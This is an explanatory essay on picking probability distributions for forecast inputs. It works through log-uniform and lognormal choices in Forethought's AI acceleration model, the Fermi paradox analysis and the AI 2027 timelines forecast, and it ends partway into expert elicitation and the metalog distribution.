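Without the figure for the stronger system, these estimates range from 5 to 28, with a geometric mean of about 13. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then. This adjustment is reasonable, but the log-uniform distribution also puts 25% of the probability between 2 and 4, where none of the estimates fell. A forecaster who accepted both the evidence and the adjustment would probably want a distribution that peaks somewhere around 8 to 16.

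The same complaint applies to r. Someone who reaches 1.2 after five adjustments presumably thinks the truth is more likely near 1.2 than near 3.5, but the log-uniform distribution makes the ranges from 1.1 to 1.3 and from 3.0 to 3.55 about equally likely. Forethought's large uncertainty about r is a reason for a wide distribution, but it doesn't by itself justify a flat one.

If two independent inputs are log-uniform, their product and ratio are not, so the modeller also has to decide which quantities to spread evenly. In Forethought's growth equation, for example, β measures how quickly software improvements become harder to find and equals p divided by r. The model draws p and r independently, so β is not spread evenly. It can lie anywhere from 0.042 to 1.5, but 37% of its probability falls between 0.167 and 0.375, compared with 23% under an even spread. Forethought defends its choice on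 the grounds that the best available evidence is directly about r. This is a good reason, but it relies on knowledge about the problem rather than on ignorance alone.

### Several hypotheses across one range

A better argument for the even spread is that it can result from averaging competing theories. Suppose a forecaster has five equally plausible theories about a compute requirement, with medians at 10^26, 10^30, 10^34, 10^38 and 10^42 FLOP. Each theory gives a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude. Although no single theory implies an even spread, their average is almost perfectly flat from 10^28 to 10^40 FLOP, with close to 5% of the probability in each order of magnitude.

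Estimates of the training compute for transformative AI also span many orders of magnitude. Biological estimates range from roughly 10^24 FLOP, for learning over a human lifetime, to about 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's figure for the whole of evolution, which is 17 orders of magnitude higher. Cotra's extrapolations from existing neural networks covered a similar range because she was very unsure how much computation a system needs for each useful piece of feedback during training. Spreading the probability evenly over about 20 orders of magnitude gives 5% to each. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the chance of reaching the requirement is then about 2.5% a year.

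Cotra's forecast behaves roughly like this. With no further improvement in computing hardware, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 34%. An 864-fold improvement, or about 3 orders of magnitude, raised it to 52%, and a further factor of 10,000 raised it to 78%. Each order of magnitude added a little over 6 percentage points in both steps.

How flat the distribution is depends on the weights given to the theories. If the forecaster with five theories gives 40% to the one centred on 10^30 and 15% to each of the others, the probability per order of magnitude rises to nearly 9% around 10^30 and falls to about 4% around 10^38. A forecaster who favours one theory should therefore use a distribution with more probability around that theory's centre.

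The choice of distribution also depends on whether it describes one hypothesis or all of them. An even spread from a single lifetime to the whole of evolution assigns a 5.9% probability to needing between 10 and 100 lifetimes of learning. That is far too high for a brute-force rerun of evolution, which nobody expects to produce intelligence after trying a few dozen brains. A distribution for that hypothesis should peak near 10^41 and put almost no probability at the low end. The 5.9% makes sense only as a forecast across all possible methods, including ones that need far less search.

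Arguments about particular hypotheses can therefore change the distribution's shape. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce designs with these traits even when simpler ones would serve human purposes almost as well. He also offers weak evidence that the compute used by one human brain in one lifetime is a reasonable reference point. Readers persuaded by this should move probability towards the low end of the range, while those who think evolution had to solve most of the hard problems by search should move it towards the high end.

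Listing the hypotheses and giving each its own peak is better if the list is nearly complete. But if a forecaster suspects that the true route to transformative AI isn't on the list, sharp peaks alone would leave gaps at values that nobody has reason to rule out. An even spread is then a fair first approximation. The forecaster can also keep the peaks for the known hypotheses and add an even spread to cover the missing ones.

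### The Fermi paradox

The log-uniform also has a well-known use outside AI, in work on the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that we expect the galaxy to contain many civilisations but have seen none. This expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replaced single estimates of these factors with probability distributions.

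They first showed why this matters with a toy model. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44. If the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. This example uses ordinary uniform distributions, so the change comes from including the uncertainty, not from spreading probability across orders of magnitude.

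In their main model, six of the seven factors are log-uniform:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of planets with life that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of civilisations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10^10 |

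The remaining factor is the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues calculated it from the rate at which life arises, and gave that rate a lognormal distribution with a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting distribution of N had a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. The probability that N is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, was 52%. The probability that N is below 10^−10, low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe, was 38%.

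The log-uniform inputs contribute little to this result. Their six lower bounds multiply to 10^−5, so they could not bring N below 10^−10 on their own. If life began on every habitable planet, they would give only about a 10% chance that N is below 1. When Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic estimate in the literature, the two probabilities were still 41% and 32%.

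The paper offers little support for the log-uniform as a default. It used a lognormal for the least-known input, and a log-uniform over a similar range would have given similar results. A log-uniform rate between 10^−100 and 10^100 origins per planet gives roughly 53% and 43%. Both distributions are so wide that nearly half of the probability lies at rates too low to matter.

The width of each factor's distribution also determined how much the evidence changed it. When Sandberg and colleagues accounted for our failure to detect other civilisations, the median share of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the kind of search, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of 2 at most. They concluded that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived. They reached the same conclusion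 when they replaced the log-uniform distributions with lognormals. It could change if the factors in our past were uncertain by less than 7 orders of magnitude, or if the share of civilisations that are detectable were radically uncertain.

A related argument by the physicist Max Tegmark depends much more on the even spread. Tegmark gave the average distance between civilisations a log-uniform distribution. If there are no others in our galaxy, that distance is probably more than about 10^21 metres, and the edge of the observable universe is only 6 orders of magnitude further away. There is no obvious upper limit, so Tegmark concluded that our nearest neighbours are probably beyond the edge. But the answer depends on the upper bound chosen. The chance that the distance is within the observable universe is 67% with a bound of 10^30 metres and 8% with a bound of 10^100 metres.

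Brian Lacki proposed replacing Tegmark's distribution with a bounded one that is flat in the logarithm of the logarithm of distance. That slows the drift towards enormous distances, but it makes the choice of units matter, because a distance has a different exponent in metres than in light years. The main attraction of the log-uniform is that it doesn't depend on units in this way.

### Wide ranges and hard edges

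The same thing happens to a compute requirement. In the toy model, the largest training run has reached 10^27 FLOP. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and the requirement is log-uniform with a lower bound of 10^27. The chance of reaching the milestone soon then depends on how far up the range extends:

| Upper bound | Probability per order of magnitude | Chance of arrival within five years |
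|---|---|---|
| 10^37 FLOP | 10% | 50% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 7% | 36% |
| 10^50 FLOP | 4% | 22% |

A forecaster might raise the upper bound to 10^50 out of caution, without thinking that such large requirements are likely. The log-uniform distribution then gives 39% of the probability to the nine orders of magnitude above 10^41, leaving less for the rest of the range. A bound meant to reflect ignorance therefore produces a fairly confident forecast that the milestone is not close. A forecaster who only wants to allow for the possibility can keep the original range and put a few per cent of the probability above it.

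Shifting the whole range also affects the forecast. In a variant of its model, Forethought simulated a gradual build-up to full automation. The simulation started from an earlier date, when less progress had been made, so it used an r between 0.57 and 5.1 and a distance to the limits of 9 to 19 years. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to the higher input values.

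Hard edges are difficult to justify for most inputs. At an r of 3.5, Forethought's log-uniform distribution is about three times as dense as the lognormal in the earlier table, and at 3.7 its density is zero. No evidence about research productivity supports such an abrupt drop. The edge does little harm when estimating the probability that r exceeds 1, but it can determine the answer to a question about extreme outcomes. The main model assigns zero probability to a speed-up of 60, although one of the source estimates for a stronger system was 417.

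Some edges have a reason. A share, for example, cannot exceed 1. In the Fermi model, Sandberg and colleagues capped the lifetime of civilisations at 10^10 years because the galaxy isn't old enough for a longer lifetime to increase N, the number of civilisations we could find.

### Ranges built from several parts

An even spread is hardest to defend when the modeller has calculated the bounds by adding smaller uncertainties. Forethought did this when estimating how far software is from its limits. It estimated that AI training would start out 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and that the limits lie another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives a total range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

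But if each part is flat and the two are independent, their sum isn't flat. The total can only be close to 16 if both parts are near the top of their ranges, while there are many ways to reach 11. The sum has a plateau from 10 to 12 and slopes down to zero on either side:

| Distance to the limits | Flat from 6 to 16 | Sum of two independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 20% | 8% |
| 8 to 10 | 20% | 25% |
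| 10 to 12 | 20% | 33% |
| 12 to 14 | 20% | 25% |
| 14 to 16 | 20% | 8% |

The peak gets sharper as the number of parts grows. Forethought's estimate of the gap beyond human learning combined seven possible gains. For example, the brain may receive too little data for its size (10 to 100,000 times), and humans have to coordinate through language (3 to 10 times). The lower ends total 4 orders of magnitude and the upper ends total 14. Forethought reduced the upper total to 10 because it found 14 extremely high and suspected some double counting. If the seven gains are independent and each is log-uniform, their total has a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, about half the 2.9 of a flat distribution from 4 to 14.

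The flat version would be correct if the parts were perfectly correlated, so that a high value for one meant an equally high value for all the others. Some dependence is plausible because the same few people guessed all the numbers, and if they were too cautious about one gain, they were probably too cautious about the rest. The true relationship is likely to be somewhere between independence and perfect correlation, which still implies a peak. A modeller can avoid the problem by giving each part its own distribution, stating how the parts depend on one another, and letting the program add them.

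### When an even spread is a reasonable choice

The log-uniform distribution works well as a first draft for a positive quantity that could plausibly differ by orders of magnitude, provided that the forecaster has a reason for each bound and no best guess between them. It is also a good approximation when several comparably plausible hypotheses cover the range. A distribution with a peak usually represents the forecaster's beliefs better if the range came from multiplying and dividing a best guess by some factor, or from adding or multiplying several uncertain parts.

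An even spread may still be good enough for the question, as it was for Forethought's chance of acceleration. Before accepting a log-uniform input, a modeller can check this by finding the value at which the model's conclusion changes, such as r = 1, and using the bounds to calculate by hand the probability that the input exceeds it. If moving either bound to another defensible value changes that probability a lot, the modeller needs better evidence about the bounds, and a different curve between them won't help much.

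## Using the lognormal for positive quantities

The lognormal is the usual choice for an input whose distribution should peak on the logarithmic scale. It covers every positive value, so it has no hard cutoffs, and two numbers specify it. These conveniences explain much of its popularity, but sometimes there is also a good reason to expect a lognormal shape.

### Products of independent factors

Adding many small independent effects tends to produce a normal distribution. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying many independent positive factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) presents this result as the multiplicative central limit theorem and connects it to Gibrat's law, which describes quantities that change at each step by a random proportion of their current size.

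*Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* (Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou) describes a second way a lognormal can arise, which needs only one source of variation. The current through a thin insulating barrier depends exponentially on barrier properties such as thickness. If those properties vary normally, the current varies lognormally, and small differences in the barrier produce large differences in current. Extrapolating an exponential trend has the same effect, because a normal error in the exponent becomes a lognormal error in the quantity.

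The product of even a few factors can be close to lognormal except in the tails. If three independent factors are each log-uniform between 1/3 and 3, the 90th percentile of their product is 4.2, compared with 4.1 for a lognormal with the same spread on the logarithmic scale. The 99.9th percentile is 18 for the product but 30 for the lognormal, even though the product can never exceed 27. *Extreme deviations and applications* derives that, for a broad class of factors, the far tail of a product comes from cases in which all the factors are about equally large, so its shape depends on the tails of the individual factors. A modeller who multiplies three or four inputs therefore has good grounds for using a lognormal to estimate the 80% interval, but much weaker grounds for using it to estimate the 99.9th percentile.

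A lognormal-looking histogram does not prove that the quantity came from multiplying factors together. *Log-normal distribution from a process that is not multiplicative but is additive* (Mouri, 2013) shows that sums of certain positive variables stay closer to a lognormal than to any normal distribution, even when the sums have many terms.

A lognormal is justified for a forecaster's beliefs if the estimate is the product of several separately uncertain numbers, but it is just a convenience if the forecaster simply named a low and a high value. For doubling times, it also avoids the problem that flat distributions have with the choice of units. If a doubling time is lognormal, the growth rate is too, with the same spread on a log scale, so the forecaster can start from either.

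### Getting the parameters from an 80% interval

Let a and b be the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal quantity, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its natural logarithm. Then:

```
ln a = μ − 1.2816 σ
ln b = μ + 1.2816 σ

adding:       μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2
subtracting:  σ = ln(b/a) / 2.563

median = e^μ = √(a · b)
mean   = median × e^(σ²/2)
mode   = median × e^(−σ²)
```

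The two quantiles fix the median at their geometric mean. Someone whose interval is 1 to 100 months gets a median of 10 months, even if they think the median is higher or lower.

The mean of a lognormal is always above the median because multiplying by a factor moves a value further than dividing by it. Starting from a median of 3 months, doubling adds 3 months while halving removes only 1.5, so these two equally likely values average more than 3 months. The gap grows with the width of the interval. If the ends of the interval differ by a factor of 3.6, the mean is only 13% above the median. For a factor of 36 it is 2.7 times the median, and for a factor of 14,400 it is more than a thousand times the median. The mode, where the density peaks, is below the median.

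Independent lognormals are easy to multiply because their medians multiply and the squares of their σ's add. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way and another by a factor of 10, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 13, not the 30 that comes from multiplying the ends of the intervals.

### The inputs to AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its supporting forecast, *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasting company FutureSearch also contributed estimates. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model, but it is still a useful example because it used lognormals for nearly everything.

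The forecast uses two methods. The first extrapolates METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, and the model calculates how long it will take to reach the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The second method starts when AI systems roughly match the best humans on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and adds up the time needed to close the remaining gaps. The table lists the main lognormal inputs other than those gaps, with the mode, median and mean implied by each interval.

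| Input | 80% interval | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required horizon (Lifland) | 1 month to 1,200 years | 1 minute | 10 years | 10,700 years |
| Required horizon (Jurkovic) | 16 to 4,000 hours | 2.4 hours | 253 hours | 2,600 hours |
| Doubling time of the horizon, March 2025 | 2.5 to 9 months | 3.7 months | 4.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Doubling time once AI reaches the RE-Bench threshold | 0.5 to 18 months | 0.4 months | 3 months | 8 months |
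| Extra time to become cheap and fast | 0.5 to 30 months | 0.3 months | 3.9 months | 14 months |
| Lead of internal over public models | 0.25 to 6 months | 0.3 months | 1.2 months | 2.6 months |

Horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. The range for the March 2025 doubling time is the same as in the earlier example about units. Lifland and Jurkovic based it on METR's doubling times of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and on a doubling time of 2.5 months for another coding benchmark.

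The gaps in the second method show that people can arrive at a lognormal in different ways. To estimate how long AI would take to learn to work without external feedback, Lifland multiplied three ranges. He estimated that removing one kind of feedback from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. That covers 5% to 50% of the full problem, so the total is 2 to 20 times larger (the write-up says 2 to 10, apparently a slip). But AI would already have solved much of the problem by then, leaving 10% to 50%. Lifland got a result of roughly 0.8 to 45 months from the AI model o3-mini. If each range is a lognormal 80% interval, the formula for their product gives the same range, with a median of 6 months. The lognormal follows from the reasoning here, because multiplying lognormals gives another lognormal.

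For complex codebases, Lifland estimated a median of 3 months, with a range extending a factor of 6 on each side. This range is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so a lognormal fits it even though the quantity isn't a product of factors. The estimate for cost and speed has less support. Lifland got a range of 0.2 to 3 years from price trends, then widened it to 0.1 to 4 years "for good measure".

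### When the stated median is not the geometric mean

Lifland and Jurkovic state that they fitted a lognormal to each gap's 80% interval, which makes the median the geometric mean of the bounds. The next table, with all figures in months, shows that Lifland's medians match this but FutureSearch's do not.

| Gap | Lifland's median and interval | FutureSearch's interval | FutureSearch's stated median | Lognormal median |
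|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 2.4 to 33.9 | 11 | 9.0 |
| Working without external feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 1.7 to 58 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 0.7 to 5.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.5 to 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 4.5 to 36 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 2 to 58.8 | 14.7 | 10.8 |

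FutureSearch's stated medians add up to 62 months, while the medians of the lognormals fitted under the stated rule add up to 46. The difference comes entirely from the fitting. Each lognormal median is lower than the stated one because, on a logarithmic scale, FutureSearch's medians all lie closer to the top of the interval than to the bottom. A lognormal has only two parameters, so it can't match both ends of the interval and a median like this. That takes a family with at least three parameters.

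Quantities whose natural minimum isn't zero need another adjustment. For the forecast, Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 2.5 to 40. A multiplier of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters subtracted 1 from both ends, fitted the lognormal and added 1 back. This gives a median of 8.6, whereas fitting the original interval would give 10.

Dates are harder to model with a lognormal because they have no natural zero, so the distribution is incomplete until the modeller says where the count starts. Lifland's 80% interval for reaching the RE-Bench threshold, described as lognormal, ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Its median is January 2027 if months are counted from the start of January 2025, but October 2026 if they are counted from the start of April 2025.

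### A required horizon of 59,000 years

Lifland's interval for the required horizon is the widest in the forecast, with a σ of 3.74. Its 1st percentile is 3.4 hours if a year means 2,000 working hours, or about 15 hours if it means calendar time. Its 99th percentile is 59,000 years. Nobody stated either percentile, so it's worth asking whether anyone would endorse them.

The low end of the lognormal is hard to accept because it gives a 4.8% probability to horizons below one working week, and Lifland considered anything below a week "highly unlikely to be enough" on real work. The requirement on METR's tasks could be lower if those tasks are harder than real work in some respects, but Lifland thought it was probably higher. Jurkovic comes closer to endorsing the low tail. The people METR paid to attempt the tasks had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so Jurkovic thought AI might beat humans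 at many coding tasks once it reached the same level. But that is a much weaker condition than matching the best engineer at all coding tasks.

Lifland defended the high end, at least as far as 1,200 years, arguing that METR's tasks might differ enormously from real work. For the requirement on real work, where the interval was one week to 12 years, Lifland would have liked "an even fatter right tail than a lognormal". The model uses the 59,000-year figure only to calculate the number of doublings needed to get there from 15 minutes, which is about 29, compared with 16 for the median. A forecaster could reasonably give a 1% chance to needing 29 doublings, even though 59,000 years is absurd as a description of a task.

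The effect on the forecast depends on the growth curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slowing growth. With the median doubling time of 4.7 months, and before any adjustment for AI speeding up research, the waits are:

| Percentile | Required horizon | Doublings | Wait, exponential | Wait, superexponential |
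|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.4 hours | 3.7 | 18 months | 15 months |
| 10th | 1 month | 9.4 | 44 months | 30 months |
| 50th | 10 years | 16.3 | 77 months | 39 months |
| 90th | 1,200 years | 23.2 | 110 months | 43 months |
| 99th | 59,000 years | 28.8 | 137 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, raising the required horizon from 10 years to 59,000 years delays the milestone by only 6 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal explains that the doubling times form a geometric series, so the horizon becomes infinite after 47 months, ten times the initial doubling time. No requirement can delay the milestone beyond that. The low tail has a larger effect, since moving from the median to the 1st percentile brings the milestone forward by 23 months. The absurd-looking top of this distribution therefore does little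 harm in nearly half of the runs, and the bottom deserves more scrutiny than it seems to need.

### Adding lognormals

The second method adds the gaps together, and a sum of lognormals is much harder to work with than a product. titotal studied the model using the medians of its inputs, but later warned that this was only an approximation, because the median of a sum of two lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians.

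This is easy to check. Two independent lognormals that each have a median of 1 and a σ of 1 have a sum with a median of about 2.44, not 2. The reason is that a sum can rise much further than it can fall. If one term is five times its median and the other is a fifth of its median, the total is 5.2. A short proof covers any number of terms with medians m₁, m₂ and so on, which add up to M. Write each term as its median times e^(σᵢzᵢ), where the z's are jointly normal with mean zero:

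```
sum / M  =  Σ wᵢ · e^(σᵢzᵢ)        where wᵢ = mᵢ / M
         ≥  e^(Σ wᵢσᵢzᵢ)           (a weighted average is never below
                                    the weighted geometric mean)
```

The exponent in the second line is normal with mean zero, so the expression on that line has a median of 1. The sum divided by M is never smaller than that expression, so its median is at least 1.

Correlation between the terms brings the median of the sum closer to the sum of the medians. If both terms always rise and fall together by the same factor, the two are equal. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one capability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. In the example with two terms, a correlation of 0.7 lowers the median of the sum from 2.44 to 2.14.

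The difference is larger for the real inputs because their distributions are wider. The medians of Lifland's six lognormal gaps add up to 25 months. With the 0.7 correlation, their total has a median of about 30 months and a mean of 68. These figures leave out a seventh gap, for the time horizon itself, which the forecasters simulated from other inputs. Running the model once with every gap at its median therefore gives an answer about five months shorter than the simulation's median, before any speed-up from AI.

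A few large draws account for much of the 68-month mean. Romeo and colleagues explain that when the terms of a sum are this broad, the largest one tends to dominate. In many of the slowest runs, one or two gaps will cause most of the delay. In Lifland's version, these are most likely to be the gap for cost and speed and the gap for lack of external feedback, whose intervals affect the late tail far more than those for parallel projects or specialised skills.

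There is no explicit formula for the distribution of a sum of lognormals. The traditional shortcut, usually credited to Fenton in 1960, approximates it with a single lognormal. The basic version matches the mean and variance of the sum. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) describes versions that match higher moments to get a better upper tail. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) warns that the shortcut can be rather inaccurate, especially in the tails, when there are few terms or the terms are wide. This applies to the six wide gaps, so a modeller should simulate their sum, as Lifland and Jurkovic did.

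### Do lognormal doubling times exaggerate fast progress?

In a public exchange with Lifland, one critic objected to using lognormals for doubling times at all. The critic argued that a lognormal gives far too much probability to extremely short doubling times, compared with an inverse Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and so makes early arrival look more likely.

The inverse Gaussian is another skewed distribution over positive values. Marshall and Olkin (2007) trace it to Schrödinger and Smoluchowski, who in 1915 derived it as the time that a randomly jittering quantity with a steady upward drift takes to reach a given level for the first time. Buchen, Partington and colleagues (2017), in *Returns and Doubling Times*, apply it to investments. If returns are normal with mean r and variance s² per period, the time for an investment to double has an inverse Gaussian distribution:

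```
mean doubling time    = ln 2 / r
shape parameter λ     = (ln 2)² / s²
variance              = mean³ / λ
```

For the March 2025 doubling time, the choice of distribution family hardly matters. An inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the lognormal puts 10.2% of its probability below 2.5 months, compared with 10% for the lognormal, and both medians are 4.7 months. Lifland replied to the critic that the two distributions looked very similar when plotted. The critic then narrowed the objection to the other doubling time, which has an interval of 0.5 to 18 months, but acknowledged that the matched inverse Gaussian had similar 10th and 90th percentiles, at 0.44 and 18.7 months.

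Calculating the rest of the distribution makes the objection weaker still. The table adds two narrower lognormals for comparison.

| Distribution of doubling time | Below 0.25 months | Below 0.5 months | Below 1 month | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 0.5 to 18 months | 3.8% | 10% | 22% | 3.0 months |
| Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance | 2.6% | 12% | 29% | 2.1 months |
| Lognormal, 1 to 9 months | 0.2% | 1.8% | 10% | 3.0 months |
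| Lognormal, 2.5 to 9 months | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 4.7 months |

The critic is right about extremely short doubling times. The lognormal gives a 1% chance to doubling times below three and a half days, and the inverse Gaussian gives about 0.1%. But when the cutoff is above roughly 11 days, the inverse Gaussian gives more probability to fast progress, and its median is also lower. The objection still fails if we match the distributions on the 80% interval instead of the mean and variance, since the inverse Gaussian's median is then about 2.3 months, compared with 3 months for the lognormal.

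The width of the interval makes a much bigger difference. Widening it from 2.5–9 months to 0.5–18 months raises the chance of a doubling time below one month from 0.1% to 22%. Narrowing the wider interval to 1–9 months, which keeps the median at 3 months, cuts that chance to 10%. The critic's more lasting complaint was about width, because in the wide distribution early arrival comes mostly from the forecasters' uncertainty rather than their central estimate of the trend.

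Lifland and Jurkovic chose the wide interval by intuitively combining adjustments for three things: growth might have accelerated by the time AI reached the RE-Bench threshold, the mix of tasks would be different, and a simple extrapolation might overshoot their milestone. The first and third were reasons for shorter doubling times, and the first two were reasons for more uncertainty. The resulting distribution has a lower median than the March 2025 one (3 months instead of 4.7) but a higher mean (8 instead of 5.4), and its 10th percentile is five times shorter, at half a month. So it's hard to say whether the adjustment made the trend faster or slower, and a forecaster who meant "somewhat faster, and less certain" may not have intended such a large change to the 10th percentile. Doubling every half month would multiply the time horizon by about 17 million in a year. The median path to the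 milestone needs only about five doublings, which would take two and a half months at that rate. That's less absurd, but 10% is a high probability to put on growth at least this fast.

The inverse Gaussian may also be the wrong replacement conceptually, because it describes random variation around a *known* average growth rate, and Lifland and Jurkovic didn't know the rate. Taken literally, the matched inverse Gaussian describes a quantity that grows by about 9% a month on average but typically moves up or down at random by a factor of 1.8 each month. No forecaster in the exchange proposed that AI's time horizon behaves this way.

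Random variation in doubling times partly cancels over several doublings. Under the scaling rule in Buchen et al., the standard deviation of the time taken, relative to its mean, is 2.2 times smaller for five doublings than for one. Ignorance of the rate doesn't cancel, because if the rate is slower than expected, every doubling takes longer. The wide interval mainly reflects this ignorance, and a lognormal is a reasonable way to express it.

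Fixing the model's structure changed the forecast far more than choosing a different distribution family would have. In the first method, replacing the lognormal doubling time with the matched inverse Gaussian shortens the median exponential path of 16 doublings by less than a month. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing one bug in how the code handled AI's speed-up of research delayed the median by about 9 months. The fixes, together with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

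## Fitting a distribution to quantiles stated by experts

FutureSearch gave three numbers for each gap in the AI 2027 model, but a lognormal could match only two of them, so the forecast did not use the stated medians. Anyone who turns an expert's answers into an input distribution can have this problem. Statisticians call the whole process elicitation, and Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes two challenges in it: helping the expert think carefully about uncertainty without being far too confident or too cautious, and building a full distribution from a few simple judgements. Even if the expert's judgements are good, the way the distribution is built can change the forecast, because most of the curve lies at values the expert never discussed.

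### The procedure

Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, so that a facilitator without training could run a competent elicitation. It is meant for groups but also works with a single expert. The fitting part of an elicitation has five steps:

1. Ask for quantiles, and for at least three of them. Two can't show whether the expert's beliefs are lopsided. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), distributions fitted to two judgements also came out wider than those fitted to three.

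2. Choose one or more families that respect the quantity's limits. SHELF's software fits normal and Student-t distributions to any quantity (a Student-t is a bell curve with heavier tails). If the user enters a lower limit, it also tries the lognormal and the gamma, and with both limits it adds the beta, which covers a bounded range.

3. Fit each family to the quantiles.

4. Show the expert what the fitted curve implies at values they didn't mention, especially in the tails.

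5. If the expert disagrees, change the judgements or the family and fit again.

In an example from SHELF's documentation, an expert gives 25, 30 and 40 as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity between 0 and 100. The best fit is a Student-t on the logarithmic scale, but the documentation suggests that a beta would be adequate and has the right bounds. The beta gives a 28.3% chance of a value below 25, compared with the expert's 25%. It also puts the 5th percentile at 15.2, a figure the expert did not provide and can now accept or reject. In *SHELF*, O'Hagan recommends an online tool called MATCH for this stage because users can watch the curve change as they revise their answers.

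In practice, people often skip the later steps. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, found only one publication that reported comparing several distributions, although SHELF recommends doing so. Researchers often seem to have kept badly fitting distributions for mathematical convenience. Some experts felt that their answers had to be symmetric because they had mostly seen normal distributions in their statistics courses.

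### Three quantiles and only two parameters

Suppose an expert gives 10^28, 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a compute requirement. The median is 3 orders of magnitude above the low value and 5 below the high one. These distances would be equal in a lognormal, so no lognormal fits all three points. A modeller who uses one anyway can match two of the points exactly and ignore the third, or spread the error over all three.

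| Lognormal fit | Below 10^28 | Below 10^31 | Above 10^36 | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's judgements | 10% | 50% | 10% | not stated |
| Through the 10th and 90th percentiles | 10% | 37% | 10% | 10^39.3 |
| Through the median and 90th percentile | 22% | 50% | 10% | 10^40.1 |
| Through the 10th percentile and median | 10% | 50% | 1.6% | 10^36.4 |
| Least squares on the probabilities | 14% | 47% | 5.5% | 10^38.2 |
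| Log loss | 14% | 44% | 8% | 10^39.0 |

Each fit that matches two of the three points exactly gets the remaining one badly wrong. The first fit raises the median tenfold, the second doubles the chance of a low requirement, and the third nearly eliminates the chance of a very high one.

The last two rows are compromises. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, as SHELF's software does. This treats a 5-point error as equally bad anywhere on the curve, even though moving from 10% to 5% halves the chance of the event and moving from 50% to 45% reduces it by only a tenth. Log loss penalises errors near 0 and 100% more heavily. For each point with stated probability p and fitted probability f, it adds −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f). In this example, it keeps more of the stated 10% chance above 10^36 than least squares does, but fits the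 median less well.

A modeller with a strong reason to expect a lognormal might accept one of these compromises. Otherwise, a family that can match all three points makes more sense.

### The three-term metalog

Keelin and Powley introduced quantile-parameterized distributions in 2011. The modeller specifies such a distribution with quantiles and their probabilities, rather than with a mean and standard deviation. The best-known family of this kind is the metalog, from Keelin (2016), in *The Metalog Distributions*. It starts from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, whose quantile formula is a centre plus a width multiplied by ln(p/(1 − p)). Keelin let the centre and the width vary with p. With three terms, the formula for the quantile at probability p is

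```
Q(p) = a1 + a2 · ln(p/(1 − p)) + a3 · (p − 0.5) · ln(p/(1 − p))
```

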